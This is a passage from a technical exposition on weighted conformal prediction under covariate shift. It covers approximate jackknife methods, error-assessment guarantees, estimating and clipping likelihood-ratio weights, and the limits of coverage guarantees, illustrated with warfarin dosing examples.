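Damping stabilises the calculation but also changes its result. If the curvature in some direction is 0.1 and damping raises it to 0.5, the calculated change in that direction is a fifth of the correct first-order change. The approximate leave-one-out models then stay too close to the model trained on all the points, so their residuals tend to be too small.

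Choosing the strength of the penalty takes extra labelled data. Prinster and colleagues tried ten strengths from 0.5 to 128 and chose the smallest for which the first-order jackknife+ covered more than 87.5% of outcomes. This was 1 for the airfoil data, 4 for wave, 8 for wine, 64 for communities and 96 for superconductivity. They set aside 200 labelled points per dataset for this tuning, as many as each model had for training. An auditor with 200 spare labelled points from the original population could use weighted split conformal prediction instead. The penalty is also part of training, so she can't change it in a finished model.

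Even a perfect approximation might not match a refit, because a neural network's objective usually has many local minima and a network trained from scratch without point $i$ may end up in a different one. The influence function follows the minimum the finished model is in, which point $i$ may have helped determine.

Unlike JAW, JAWA needs the model's gradients and second derivatives. Random forests have no such derivatives, and the JAWA experiments used only neural networks.

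### Coverage and running time

Prinster and colleagues tested JAWA at orders 1, 2 and 3 on the same five datasets as JAW, with a coverage target of 90% and 200 runs. They compared it with the jackknife, the jackknife+ and the jackknife-minmax, all using the same approximate models but without likelihood-ratio weights. On the airfoil, wine and communities data, only JAWA consistently reached or nearly reached the target. All the methods did well on the wave data, where the shift had not harmed the jackknife+. On the superconductivity data, JAWA did better than the jackknife and the jackknife+ at every order.

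"Nearly reached" is weaker than the JAW result, where average coverage was above 90% in all ten comparisons. But the JAW experiments used a different neural network, so the two sets of results don't show how much the approximation lowers coverage. The comparison with unweighted methods mainly shows that the weights still help when the leave-one-out models are approximate.

The saving in time is much clearer. Prinster and colleagues timed both methods with the JAWA network on an eight-core personal computer:

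| Dataset | JAW | JAWA, order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 58 min 39 s | 1 s | 3 s | 11 s |
| Wine | 59 min 18 s | 2 s | 4 s | 12 s |
| Wave | 1 h 24 min 24 s | 4 s | 6 s | 16 s |
| Superconductivity | 1 h 26 min 53 s | 7 s | 11 s | 21 s |
| Communities | 1 h 25 min 42 s | 8 s | 14 s | 23 s |

On the airfoil data, JAW took about 320 times as long as third-order JAWA. It refit the network once for each of the 200 training points, and each refit took nearly 18 seconds. Training the same network on 2,534 patients would require almost 13 times as many refits, each taking almost 13 times as long, so JAW would run for about six and a half days on the same computer.

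These networks are tiny by current standards. Giordano and colleagues' method factorises a matrix with one row and one column per model parameter. The matrix has about 6 million entries for the communities network, but would have a trillion for a network with a million parameters. Alaa and van der Schaar avoid inverting the matrix explicitly by repeatedly multiplying it by vectors. They still name scalability as a key limitation, because the computation grows at least linearly with both the number of training points and the number of parameters.

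### Fewer leave-one-out models

In *JAWS-X*, Prinster and colleagues reduce the number of refits and keep finite-sample guarantees, without placing conditions on the training objective. Both of their methods allow test inputs to depend on the training data, but the formulas are simpler under ordinary covariate shift.

The first method, JAW-KLOO, refits the model only for a subset $S$ of $K$ training points. It leaves out each of these in turn and always trains on all the points outside $S$. The normalised weights now include only the subset and the new point:

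$$p_i^S(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j \in S} w(X_j) + w(x)} \quad (i \in S), \qquad p_{n+1}^S(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j \in S} w(X_j) + w(x)} .$$

The endpoints are computed as in JAW. If $S$ is fixed in advance, the coverage guarantee is still $1-2\alpha$, because the points outside $S$ can be treated as part of the fitting algorithm, which makes the procedure an ordinary JAW on a training set of $K$ points.

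With fewer points in the sum, the new point has a larger share of the weight, and the interval is infinite once this share exceeds $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 points of average weight 1, the interval is infinite for any new patient with a weight above about 2.2, which includes everyone over 70 in the two-hospital example.

Prinster and colleagues mostly choose the $K$ points with the largest weights, which raises this limit. But the choice then depends on the data, so the proof no longer applies. Suppose the first hospital has 200 training patients, about 40 of them over 70, and the model is almost exact for the older patients but off by 1 mg for every younger one. The 20 largest weights all belong to older patients, so the intervals are extremely narrow and miss every younger patient. Half of the patients at the second hospital are younger, so coverage there is at most about 50%,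 below the 80% that the theorem would guarantee if it applied. Choosing the subset at random, without looking at the data, avoids the problem.

### Weighted CV+

The second method adds likelihood-ratio weights to CV+ with $K$ folds. Write $\hat\mu_{-k(i)}$ for the model fitted without point $i$'s fold and $R_i^{\mathrm{CV}}$ for its error on point $i$. With $p_i(x)$ and $\hat q^w$ as in JAW, the interval is

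$$\Big[ -\hat q^{w}\big\{-(\hat\mu_{-k(i)}(x) - R_i^{\mathrm{CV}})\big\},\ \ \hat q^{w}\big\{\hat\mu_{-k(i)}(x) + R_i^{\mathrm{CV}}\big\} \Big].$$

The guaranteed coverage is $1-2\alpha$ minus a term that is roughly the expected share of the total weight in one fold. With ten folds, equal weights and $\alpha = 0.1$, this term is about 10 percentage points, so the guaranteed coverage is about 70%. Unweighted CV+ has a guarantee much closer to 80% because of the argument from averaged p-values, but the weighted proof extends only the tournament argument. To guarantee 80% with ten folds, an auditor would need an $\alpha$ of about 0.05.

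The published proof makes the same mistake as the JAW proof by assuming that a training point is as likely to be strange as the new one. Conditioning fixes this here too, but slightly changes the result. We can add hypothetical patients from the training population to fill the new patient's fold, then shuffle the folds and the files within them. Given the folds, each file belongs to the new patient with probability proportional to its weight. The tournament argument then limits the probability of a miss to $2\alpha$ plus the expected share of the *heaviest* fold. If a few patients have most of the weight, the heaviest fold's share can be much larger than the average fold's.

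### Losses in width and consistency

Prinster and colleagues tested both methods under ordinary covariate shift on four of the five datasets, all except wave. They used a neural network, 200 training points and 200 test points, and repeated each experiment 20 times. They also tried a random version of JAW-KLOO, which draws points with probabilities proportional to their weights and applies the unweighted jackknife+ to the sample. The theorem doesn't cover this version either.

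All three methods had average coverage above 90% in every condition tested. Prinster and colleagues' charts show differences in width and consistency. Weighted CV+ gave intervals about as wide as JAW's, even with few folds. JAW-KLOO with the largest weights gave much wider intervals when $K$ was small, and the random version had more variable coverage. Both JAW-KLOO versions often gave uninformative intervals with fewer than 20 models. In protein-design experiments with 192 training points, weighted CV+ again gave intervals about as wide as JAW's, with as few as four models.

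Ten-fold weighted CV+ therefore looks like the best compromise for most audits, despite its weaker formal guarantee. It works with any type of model, without access to its internals. At 18 seconds per fit, it would take about three minutes on the airfoil data, compared with an hour for JAW. JAWA would save most of that time, but an audit rarely has to finish in seconds. JAWA's speed matters most for networks so large that even ten refits take too much compute, but its conditions are especially hard to check for those networks.

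## Estimating the probability that a prediction is wrong

Error assessment, the second kind of audit, estimates the probability that a prediction's error is within a limit chosen in advance. Prinster and colleagues give an example from cancer treatment. An overdose can kill the patient and an underdose is less effective against the cancer, so a doctor wants to know how likely the recommended dose is to be within about 10% of the best one.

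### Running the interval method backwards

Let $\tau$ be the tolerance, the largest error the user will accept. The acceptable outcomes for a new input $x$ are those between $\hat\mu(x)-\tau$ and $\hat\mu(x)+\tau$. A larger $\alpha$ gives a narrower interval, so the auditor raises $\alpha$ until the interval fits inside this range. If $\alpha_E$ is the smallest level at which it fits, the estimated probability that the prediction is acceptable is $1-\alpha_E$. If the interval doesn't fit at any level, the estimate is zero.

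With JAW as the interval method, this is called JAW-E. It needs no search, because the estimate is the smaller of two sums of normalised weights:

$$1-\alpha_E = \min\Big\{ \sum_{i:\ \hat\mu_{-i}(x)+R_i \,\le\, \hat\mu(x)+\tau} p_i(x),\ \ \sum_{i:\ \hat\mu_{-i}(x)-R_i \,\ge\, \hat\mu(x)-\tau} p_i(x) \Big\}.$$

For weighted split conformal prediction, the estimate is just the total normalised weight of the calibration points with errors of at most $\tau$.

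In the nine-point example, the full model predicts 10.0. With a tolerance of 2.5, the acceptable outcomes run from 7.5 to 12.5. Only point 7's interval, [7.3, 13.3], extends past this range, and it does so at both ends. Without weights, both sums are 8/10, so the estimate is 80%. When points 4 and 7 have three times the weight of the others, both sums fall to 10/14, or 71%.

Prinster and colleagues also give a floor, meant as a worst case. JAW's guarantee is $1-2\alpha$, so the floor is $1-2\alpha_E$, which is 60% without weights and 6/14, or 43%, with them. The floor is zero when the estimate is 50% or less. For example, with a tolerance of 1.2, five of the nine upper ends and six of the nine lower ends are within range, so the unweighted estimate is 50% and its floor is zero.

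### A guarantee for a level chosen from the data

The floor comes from a general theorem. Suppose that under covariate shift an interval method covers with probability at least $1-c_1\alpha-c_2$. For weighted split conformal prediction $c_1=1$ and $c_2=0$, and for JAW $c_1=2$ and $c_2=0$. Theorem 3 of Prinster and colleagues then states that

$$P\{|Y_{n+1}-\hat\mu(X_{n+1})| \le \tau\} \ \ge\ 1-c_1\alpha_E-c_2$$

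whenever the right-hand side is positive.

The proof in Prinster and colleagues' supplement has two steps. First, the interval at level $\alpha_E$ lies inside the tolerance, so the prediction is acceptable whenever this interval covers the outcome. Second, by the coverage guarantee, the interval covers the outcome with probability at least $1-c_1\alpha_E-c_2$.

The first step is correct, but the second applies the coverage guarantee where its conditions aren't met. The guarantee holds for an $\alpha$ chosen before seeing the data, whereas $\alpha_E$ depends on the residuals, the weights and the new input. The problem is visible in the inequality, which compares a single number with a quantity that changes from one audit to the next.

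A simple counterexample uses split conformal prediction with nine calibration points and no shift. Suppose the model's error is within the tolerance for 80% of patients. The probability that all nine calibration errors are within the tolerance is $0.8^9$, or 0.134. When they all are, the audit reports 90%, and under the theorem the prediction should be acceptable with probability at least 0.9. But the new patient is independent of the calibration patients, so the probability is still 0.8.

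More data reduces the size of these overstatements but not their frequency. With 99 calibration points, the reported figure is above 80% in more than a third of audits, usually by only a few percentage points.

### What holds on average

In the example, an average of 7.2 calibration errors are within the tolerance, so the average reported probability is 72%, below the true 80%. In general, weighted split conformal prediction also gives probabilities that are too low on average.

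We can see why by considering the shuffled files again. The model is fixed, so the set of files determines which of the $n+1$ predictions are outside the tolerance. Let $v$ be the total normalised weight of the files whose predictions are outside it. Given the set, the new prediction is wrong with probability $v$.

The reported error probability $\alpha_E$ is the weight of the wrong calibration files plus the new patient's own weight, because the method treats her error as infinite. If her prediction is wrong, this sum is exactly $v$. If it is right, the sum is larger. So $\alpha_E$ is never below $v$, and averaging over all sets gives

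$$P\{\text{the prediction is wrong}\} \le \mathbb{E}[\alpha_E].$$

If the weights are right, weighted split conformal prediction therefore does not understate the error rate on average across many audits, although an individual report can still understate it.

The argument also requires the tolerance to be the same for every patient, but under a 10% rule, the tolerance in milligrams varies with the predicted dose. Suppose half of the patients have predicted doses of 5 mg and errors of 1 mg, and the other half have predicted doses of 20 mg and errors of 3 mg. The tolerances are 0.5 and 2 mg, so every prediction is wrong. But for a 20 mg patient, the method counts the 1 mg errors as acceptable and estimates the probability of a wrong prediction as about 50%. Dividing each error by the predicted dose solves this, because the tolerance is then 0.1 for everyone. Prinster and colleagues define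 error assessment for general score functions, which allows relative errors.

### Why JAW-E can be too optimistic even on average

The average result does not extend to JAW-E. JAW-E estimates how often the full model is right, but its residuals come from models trained on one fewer point. An artificial algorithm shows how this mismatch can cause errors.

Suppose there is no shift, the outcome is always 0, and 20% of inputs are "hard". For hard inputs, the fitted model predicts 0.9 if the number of training points is even and 1.1 if it is odd. For all other inputs, it predicts 0. With 99 training points and a tolerance of 1, the full model is wrong for exactly the hard inputs, so it is right 80% of the time.

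The leave-one-out models are trained on 98 points, so their residuals are 0 or 0.9. For an ordinary new input, all 99 of their intervals are within the tolerance, and JAW-E estimates a 99% probability that the prediction is within the tolerance. For a hard input, the acceptable range is 0.1 to 2.1. The leave-one-out models predict 0.9, which is inside this range, so every ordinary training point raises the estimate. JAW-E estimates a probability of about 79%, although the prediction is certainly wrong.

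Averaged over both kinds of input, the estimate is 95% and the floor is 90%, but the true probability is 80%, so even the floor can be too high on average.

Few real models change their predictions so abruptly because of one extra patient. If removing one training point never changes any prediction by more than $\varepsilon$, the average JAW-E estimate is at most the probability of an error within $\tau+2\varepsilon$, by an argument like the one for split conformal prediction. For a stable algorithm, the average estimate should therefore be close to or below the true probability, though an auditor usually can't verify stability.

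The original coverage guarantee does support a weaker use of JAW-E with any algorithm. Suppose the auditor decides beforehand to approve a prediction only if the estimate is at least 90%, which is the same as requiring the interval at $\alpha=0.1$ to fit inside the tolerance. If an approved prediction is wrong, this interval must have missed the outcome. The probability that a prediction is both approved and wrong is therefore at most 20% for JAW and 10% for weighted split.

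These limits are shares of all patients. If only half of the patients get an approval, up to 40% of the approved predictions could be wrong with JAW-E, or 20% with weighted split. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn more generally that coverage can be far below its nominal rate among cases selected using the data.

### Repairs for data-dependent levels

Statisticians have studied coverage levels that depend on the data. In *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023) consider an analyst who asks for 95% prediction sets in a problem with two classes, finds that most sets contain both classes, and switches to 80%. The standard guarantee no longer applies because she chose the new level after seeing the results.

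Their solution is a guarantee for all levels at once. From the calibration errors, they compute a lower confidence band for the whole distribution of the error. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration sample, the band is below the true distribution everywhere, so it doesn't matter which level the analyst picks. For error assessment, the height of the band at $\tau$ is a lower bound on the probability that the prediction is acceptable. In their simplest version, with $m$ calibration points, this bound is

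$$\frac{\text{number of calibration errors} \le \tau}{m} - \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

At 95% confidence, the bound is 55% when there are nine calibration errors and all are within the tolerance. With 1,267 calibration patients, which is half of the Seoul training data, the second term is 3.8 percentage points.

If the tolerance was fixed before anyone saw the errors, the auditor doesn't need a band for every tolerance. The number of acceptable calibration errors then has a binomial distribution. In the earlier example, all nine errors were acceptable, so by the usual exact bound the auditor can report with 95% confidence that the model is right for at least 72% of patients.

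Both bounds need independent calibration data from the test population. Under covariate shift, the weighted total is no longer a binomial count, and leave-one-out residuals aren't independent of each other, so neither bound repairs JAW-E.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, weaken the guarantee instead of widening the margin. An e-value is a non-negative random quantity whose expected value is at most 1. They use the new point's error divided by the mean of all $n+1$ errors. This ratio has an expected value of exactly 1 when the data are exchangeable. Their prediction set at level $\alpha$ contains the outcomes for which the ratio is below $1/\alpha$.

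If the set misses at a level $\tilde\alpha$, the ratio must be at least $1/\tilde\alpha$. This is true however anyone chose the level, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{P\{\text{miss} \mid \tilde\alpha\}}{\tilde\alpha}\right] \le 1 .$$

The inequality limits how often an audit can report a small error probability and still be wrong, because each such miss counts for $1/\tilde\alpha$.

The method gives more cautious reports than counting does. Suppose the nine residuals in our example were calibration errors of a fixed model. They add up to 10.9, so with a tolerance of 2.5, the largest e-value set inside the tolerance has $\tilde\alpha = (1+10.9/2.5)/10 = 0.536$. The report is $1 - 0.536$, or about 46%, compared with 80% from counting.

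When the tolerance is fixed in advance, this caution is unnecessary. The ordinary split report already satisfies the same inequality, even with likelihood-ratio weights, because $\alpha_E$ equals $v$ whenever the prediction is wrong. E-values help when the tolerance varies between patients or when someone picks it after looking at the errors.

Gauthier and colleagues also derive a simpler bound, that coverage is at least $1-\mathbb{E}[\tilde\alpha]$, but only as an approximation for levels that vary little. It can fail when, for example, half of all audits report an error probability of 50% and their predictions are always wrong, while the other half report 1% and their predictions are never wrong. The ratio inequality holds in this case, but the true error rate is 50% and the average reported one is 25.5%.

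In *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025), Gauthier, Bach and Jordan apply the same reversal to classification. For example, a doctor who can investigate only three diagnoses fixes the size of the prediction set at three, and the method returns the level $\tilde\alpha$. To estimate the average level $\mathbb{E}[\tilde\alpha]$, they treat each calibration point in turn as the new point and average the resulting levels. If the data are independent, the scores are bounded and some further conditions hold, the error of this estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) restates the coverage bound without mentioning the approximation. The bound applies to the average over patients, so a low $\tilde\alpha$ for one patient does not guarantee that her own probability of error is low.

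### Predictive distributions

A conformal predictive distribution gives probabilities for every threshold at once. It keeps the sign of each error, $e_i = Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i)$, which absolute residuals discard. For a calibration set with weights, and ignoring ties, the estimated probability that the outcome is at most $y$ is

$$Q(y) = \sum_{i:\ e_i < y-\hat\mu(x)} p_i(x) + u\,p_{n+1}(x),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that spreads out the new patient's own weight.

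If the nine residuals are again calibration errors of a fixed model, the unweighted distribution puts 80% of the probability between 7.5 and 12.5, the same probability that error assessment gives. It also gives a separate probability for an error in each direction. If point 7's outcome was above its prediction, the probability of an outcome above 12.5 is between 10% and 20%, and the probability of an outcome below 7.5 is at most 10%. With warfarin, the first error risks a clot and the second a bleed, so a doctor may want to treat them differently.

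Prinster and colleagues noted in 2022 that predictive distributions could provide error assessments, but only for exchangeable data and for scores that increase with the outcome. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues added the likelihood-ratio weights in *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*. A valid predictive distribution should be calibrated, meaning that $Q$ evaluated at the true outcome is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Jonkers and colleagues conjectured that the weighted version has this property and supported the conjecture with simulations.

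The shuffled files give a short proof that $Q$ is uniform in the split version. If we sort the files by signed error and lay their normalised weights end to end, they fill the range from 0 to 1. The new patient is file $j$ with probability $p_j$, which is also the length of file $j$'s segment, and $Q$ at her outcome is then a uniformly random point in that segment. $Q$ is therefore uniform over the whole range. Tied errors merge into one longer segment.

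Even when $Q$ is calibrated in this sense, a probability read from it can be wrong, because calibration concerns $Q$ at the true outcome and a doctor reads $Q$ at a chosen dose. The value at that dose still depends on the calibration sample, so a reported 10% risk of bleeding can be too low for the same reason that a split report of 90% can be wrong.

### Ranking errors and getting the probabilities right

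Prinster and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to evaluate how well JAW-E separates acceptable predictions from unacceptable ones. AUROC is the probability that a random acceptable prediction gets a higher estimate than a random unacceptable one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

The experiments compared JAW-E with the unweighted error-assessment versions of the jackknife+, CV+ and split conformal prediction on the five shifted datasets. The tolerances were evenly spaced between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the leave-one-out residuals. In the main results, which use random forests and average only five runs, JAW-E was about as good as the jackknife+ and CV+ for most tolerances and datasets, and better on the wine data. The supplement reports similar results for neural networks and gives the number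 of runs as 50.

The weights helped less than might be expected, given that only JAW-E takes the shift into account. Prinster and colleagues suggest that JAW-E's smaller effective sample size, about 50 instead of 200, cancels part of the benefit. When they computed the other methods' estimates from only 50 points, without retraining the models on less data, those methods' AUROC fell.

But AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. If JAW-E reported 45% instead of 90% and 40% instead of 80%, its AUROC would be unchanged. Unweighted split conformal prediction with absolute errors only counts the calibration errors within the tolerance, so it gives every patient the same estimate. Its AUROC within a single run is 0.5, even if it reports 80% for everyone and exactly 80% of the predictions are acceptable.

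A clinician who acts on "at least 75%" needs that number to be right. One could test this by grouping the test predictions by their estimate and counting how many in each group are within the tolerance. If the estimates are reliable, about 80% of the predictions with 80% estimates should be within it. Prinster and colleagues had the test outcomes to do this, but they report only AUROC for error assessment.

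## When the weights are unknown, wrong or extreme

JAW's guarantee assumes that the auditor knows the likelihood ratio. In practice, she has labelled records from the first hospital and unlabelled ones from the second, so she must estimate the ratio from the inputs in both, and her estimate may be wrong. Even the true ratio can produce infinite intervals if some kinds of patients are common at the second hospital but rare at the first.

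### Estimating weights with a classifier

One could estimate the two input distributions separately and divide one by the other, but that is hard with more than a few inputs. A classifier avoids the problem. Give every training input the label $C=0$ and every test input the label $C=1$, and train a classifier to predict the label from the input. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(C=1 \mid x)}{P(C=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(C=1)}{P(C=0)}\, w(x).$$

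The first factor on the right depends only on how many records each hospital supplied, so it is constant across patients and cancels in the normalised weights. If the classifier estimates a probability $\hat p(x)$ that a patient with input $x$ comes from the second hospital, the patient's estimated weight is the odds, $\hat w(x) = \hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$.

Suppose 40 of 200 training patients and 50 of 100 new patients are over 70. The odds that an older patient comes from the second hospital are 50 to 40, or 1.25. For a younger patient they are 50 to 160, or 0.3125. An older patient therefore gets four times the weight of a younger one, as in the earlier two-hospital example.

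Another way to estimate the weights is moment matching, which means choosing weights to give the training inputs the same averages as the test inputs. *KMM-CP* uses a kernel version of this method.

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the weights for their shifted airfoil data with logistic regression and with a random forest. Average coverage was 91.0% with either classifier, compared with 90.8% with the true weights and 82.2% without weights. In about 2% of cases the random forest estimated the probability of belonging to the test set as exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers clipped its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. The random forest's intervals varied more in length than those from logistic regression, and some were much longer.

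When they also estimated weights for test data that had not shifted, logistic regression gave almost the same results as no weighting. The random forest fitted differences that weren't there, which made coverage and interval length slightly more variable.

Prinster and colleagues repeated the comparison for JAW on their five datasets, with the same two kinds of classifier and 1,000 runs. The histograms of coverage with estimated weights largely overlapped those with the true weights. The histograms show only coverage, so we can't tell from them whether the estimated weights made the intervals wider.

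A real audit is likely to be harder than these tests. In all of them, the logarithm of the true ratio was a linear function of the inputs, as logistic regression assumes. The test points also came from the same pool as the training points, so no kind of test input was missing from the training data.

The shifts were fairly mild too. If an input has a normal distribution and its mean moves by $b$ standard deviations, the effective sample size is about $e^{-b^2}$ times the original. Prinster and colleagues reduced theirs from 200 to about 50, equivalent to moving one such input by 1.2 standard deviations. With several independent inputs, the factors multiply. If each of the 17 clinical variables in the warfarin models moved by half a standard deviation, the effective sample size would fall to 1.4% of the original, or about 36 of the 2,534 patients in Seoul.

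### What an error in the weights costs

Suppose the auditor fits the classifier on separate data, which include neither the labelled patients nor the new one. For the rest of the audit, $\hat w$ is then a fixed function. It may be wrong for the second hospital, but it is the exact likelihood ratio for some other population, whose input distribution is

$$d\hat P_X(x) = \frac{\hat w(x)}{\mathbb{E}[\hat w(X)]}\, dP_X(x),$$

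with the expectation over the training population. This only requires $\hat w$ to be non-negative with a positive, finite mean. JAW's theorem applies to a new patient from that population and guarantees her at least $1-2\alpha$ coverage.

The actual new patient comes from $\tilde P_X$. Her outcome depends on her inputs in the same way, so only the distribution of the inputs differs. Switching from $\hat P_X$ to $\tilde P_X$ changes the probability of any event by at most the *total variation distance* between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. Therefore

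$$P\{Y_{n+1} \in \hat C(X_{n+1})\} \ \ge\ 1-2\alpha-\mathrm{TV}(\hat P_X,\tilde P_X), \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \frac12\, \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat w(X)}{\mathbb{E}[\hat w(X)]}-w(X)\right| .$$

If half of the second hospital's patients are over 70 but the weights imply a share of 35%, and the weights are right within each age group, the distance is 0.15. At $\alpha=0.1$, the guaranteed coverage falls from 80% to 65%.

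*Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) used this argument for weighted split conformal prediction, to build intervals for the outcome a person would have had under a different treatment. People who receive a treatment often differ from those who don't, so this is also a covariate shift problem. Outside randomised experiments, the ratio is usually unknown. The paper's guarantee starts from $1-\alpha$, so in the example it falls from 90% to 75%.

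The argument holds even if the classifier is of the wrong type. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) applies it to shifts in inputs and outcomes together, and the bound still holds when the model for the ratio is misspecified. *Uncertainty Quantification for Topological Treatment Effects* (2026) concludes that the loss of coverage disappears in large samples if the normalised estimate converges to the true ratio on average. Neither result gives the size of the distance in an auditor's own case.

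The actual loss is usually smaller than the bound. In the two-group example, it equals 0.15 times the difference in coverage between younger and older patients. If the intervals cover 95% of the younger patients and 70% of the older ones, coverage at the second hospital is 3.75 percentage points lower than in the population that the weights imply. If they cover both groups equally well, there is no loss. When older patients have the larger errors, as in this example, overestimating their share would raise coverage because it gives those errors too much weight.

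This is also why Lei and Candès build their intervals from estimated conditional quantiles. Average coverage is approximately right if either the quantiles or the weights are accurate, a property known as *double robustness*. If the quantiles are accurate, coverage is also about right for every kind of patient, and errors in the weights have little effect.

### Fitting the weights on the audited data

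Separate data for fitting the weights is harder to get with JAW than with weighted split. Weighted split can fit the weights on the model's training data, as Lei and Candès do. JAW uses every labelled patient, so the auditor needs other records from the first hospital. These records can lack a discharge dose, since the classifier only uses inputs. She also needs records of earlier patients from the second hospital, because she must not fit the weights on the patients she audits.

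The experiments above didn't follow this rule. Tibshirani and colleagues fitted the classifier to the same inputs that they then weighted and tested, and Prinster and colleagues followed their approach. The bound therefore does not cover those results, although they were good.

Reusing the training inputs to estimate the weights can even help. Suppose that 50 of the 200 training patients (25%) are over 70, although the first hospital's long-run share is 20%. The true weights, 2.5 and 0.625, then give the older patients 57% of the total weight. Weights estimated from the sample itself, 2 and 0.667, correct for this chance imbalance and give the older patients exactly 50%, their share at the second hospital.

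Pournaderi studied weighted split in large samples, with ratio models that have a fixed number of parameters, and found that fitting the ratio on the calibration inputs can make coverage vary less than using the true ratio. An auditor can measure this variation with the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data. She has to refit the weights on every resample, because keeping them fixed gives the wrong variance.

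### Correct weights and poor overlap

If a group makes up 2% of the first hospital's patients but half of the second's, a patient in this group has a weight of $0.5/0.02 = 25$, and any other patient has a weight of 0.51. If 4 of 200 training patients are in the group, the weights add up to 200 and their squares to about 2,550, so the effective sample size is about 16.

For a new patient from the group, the normalised weight is $25/(200+25) = 0.11$. This exceeds $\alpha = 0.1$, so her JAW interval is the whole real line. Half of the second hospital's patients get an infinite interval for this reason. The number of group members in a sample of 200 varies, but about 79% of samples contain five or fewer, which makes every interval for the group infinite.

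The other new patients get finite intervals if the training residuals allow it, but those intervals depend on very few people. Each of the four group members has 12.5% of the weight. If they have the four largest upper ends, the running total of the weights passes 90% only at the last of them, so that patient alone sets the upper endpoint.

Enough labelled data will make these intervals finite. When the training weights average 1, a patient with weight $w$ gets a finite interval only if $n$ is at least $w(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. For a weight of 25, that means 225 training patients at $\alpha = 0.1$, or 475 at $\alpha = 0.05$, the level at which JAW guarantees 90% coverage. Oversampling the rare group would require fewer patients, but the weights would then have to reflect the new mix of training patients.

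An infinite interval always contains the outcome, so auditors can't detect it from average coverage. They can't detect it from the median width either if fewer than half of the intervals are infinite. Prinster and colleagues report both measures and acknowledge in their conclusion that JAW can give overly large intervals when a test point's normalised weight approaches or exceeds $\alpha$.

An experiment on the airfoil data compared JAW, the weighted jackknife+, with the jackknife+ as the covariate shift increased in steps. It used a random forest and 200 runs at each step. JAW's average coverage stayed high even under the strongest shift, while the jackknife+ lost coverage. But JAW's coverage varied more from run to run as the shift grew.

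To find out why JAW's coverage varied more under covariate shift, the researchers compared JAW under one shift with the jackknife+ on unshifted data. They limited the jackknife+ to as many training points as JAW's effective sample size. Over 1,000 runs, the two histograms of coverage were nearly the same, for both neural networks and random forests. They conclude that the smaller effective sample size explains most or all of the extra variation. They discuss only coverage, so we don't know how many of JAW's intervals were still short enough to be useful under the strongest shifts.

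### When more data helps slowly

Coverage normally approaches its target at the rate $1/\sqrt n$, so halving a typical deviation takes four times as much data. Pournaderi proves that, when the errors have a continuous distribution, weighted split has this rate if and only if the average squared weight in the training population is finite, regardless of how large the largest possible weight is.

The condition can fail for ordinary distributions. If an input is normally distributed with the same mean at both hospitals, the average squared weight is infinite when the standard deviation at the second hospital is at least 1.41 times that at the first. At a ratio of 1.73, Pournaderi's theory gives a rate of about $n^{-1/3}$, as long as the errors stop depending on the weights in the far tail. At that rate, halving a typical deviation takes about eight times as much data.

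### Capping the weights

Extreme weights can be capped. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) motivates capping with an example in which the true weights can lead to coverage below the target. Part of the test population lies in a tiny region with enormous weights. If the calibrated threshold falls inside that region, the prediction sets cover the people in it and miss almost everyone else, so coverage approaches the region's share of the test population.

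The example does not contradict the 2019 theorem. It uses one threshold for all test points, so it cannot include the new patient's own weight at infinity, and the theorem guarantees coverage only on average over calibration samples.

Capping the weights weakens the coverage guarantee, because capped weights imply a different population. In the overlap example, lowering the cap to 10 reduces the normalised weight of a new patient from the group to 6.7%, which makes her interval finite. But the weights now imply that the group makes up 29% of the second hospital's patients instead of 50%. The total variation distance between the implied and actual populations is 0.21, which lowers JAW's guaranteed coverage from 80% to 59%.

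### Inputs that the training data cannot contain

JAW's theorem allows for poor overlap but not for a complete lack of it, such as when only the second hospital admits patients over 80. With true weights, the auditor would notice the problem because calculating them would require dividing by zero. Estimated weights may still be finite, so she could miss it.

Logistic regression, for example, assumes that the log odds change linearly with age. If the odds double every ten years and a 65-year-old patient has a weight of 1, the model assigns a weight of 4 to an 85-year-old, even if the training data include no one like her. With 200 training patients whose weights average 1, her normalised weight is about 2%. Her interval is finite and looks like anyone else's, even though it is based entirely on younger patients.

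Because all patients over 80 come from the second hospital, a random forest is more likely to give them a probability of 1. Lei and Candès keep the resulting infinite weight and return the whole real line as the interval. Clipping the probability at 0.99 replaces the infinite weight with odds of 99. If the training weights average 1 on the same scale, a new patient with a weight of 99 has a normalised weight of 33% among 200 training patients, but only 3.8% among 2,534. Clipping therefore gives her a finite interval in the larger dataset.

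The total variation bound still applies to such a population because it doesn't use the true ratio. But reweighting the training data can't add patients over 80, so the distance is at least the share of patients over 80 at the second hospital. If that share is 10%, JAW's guarantee at $\alpha=0.1$ is at most 70%, even with perfect weights for everyone else.

### No exact guarantee for an unknown shift

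In *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage for every covariate shift when the ratio is unknown. Their result applies to labelled data from one population and unlabelled data from another, where inputs and outcomes have continuous distributions.

Suppose a method guarantees, for every covariate shift of this kind and a finite sample, that with 95% confidence its prediction sets miss at most 10% of outcomes. Then almost every possible outcome must lie in the prediction set with probability at least 85%. For warfarin, this applies to a dose of 500 mg as well as one of 5 mg. A similar result holds for methods that guarantee average coverage.

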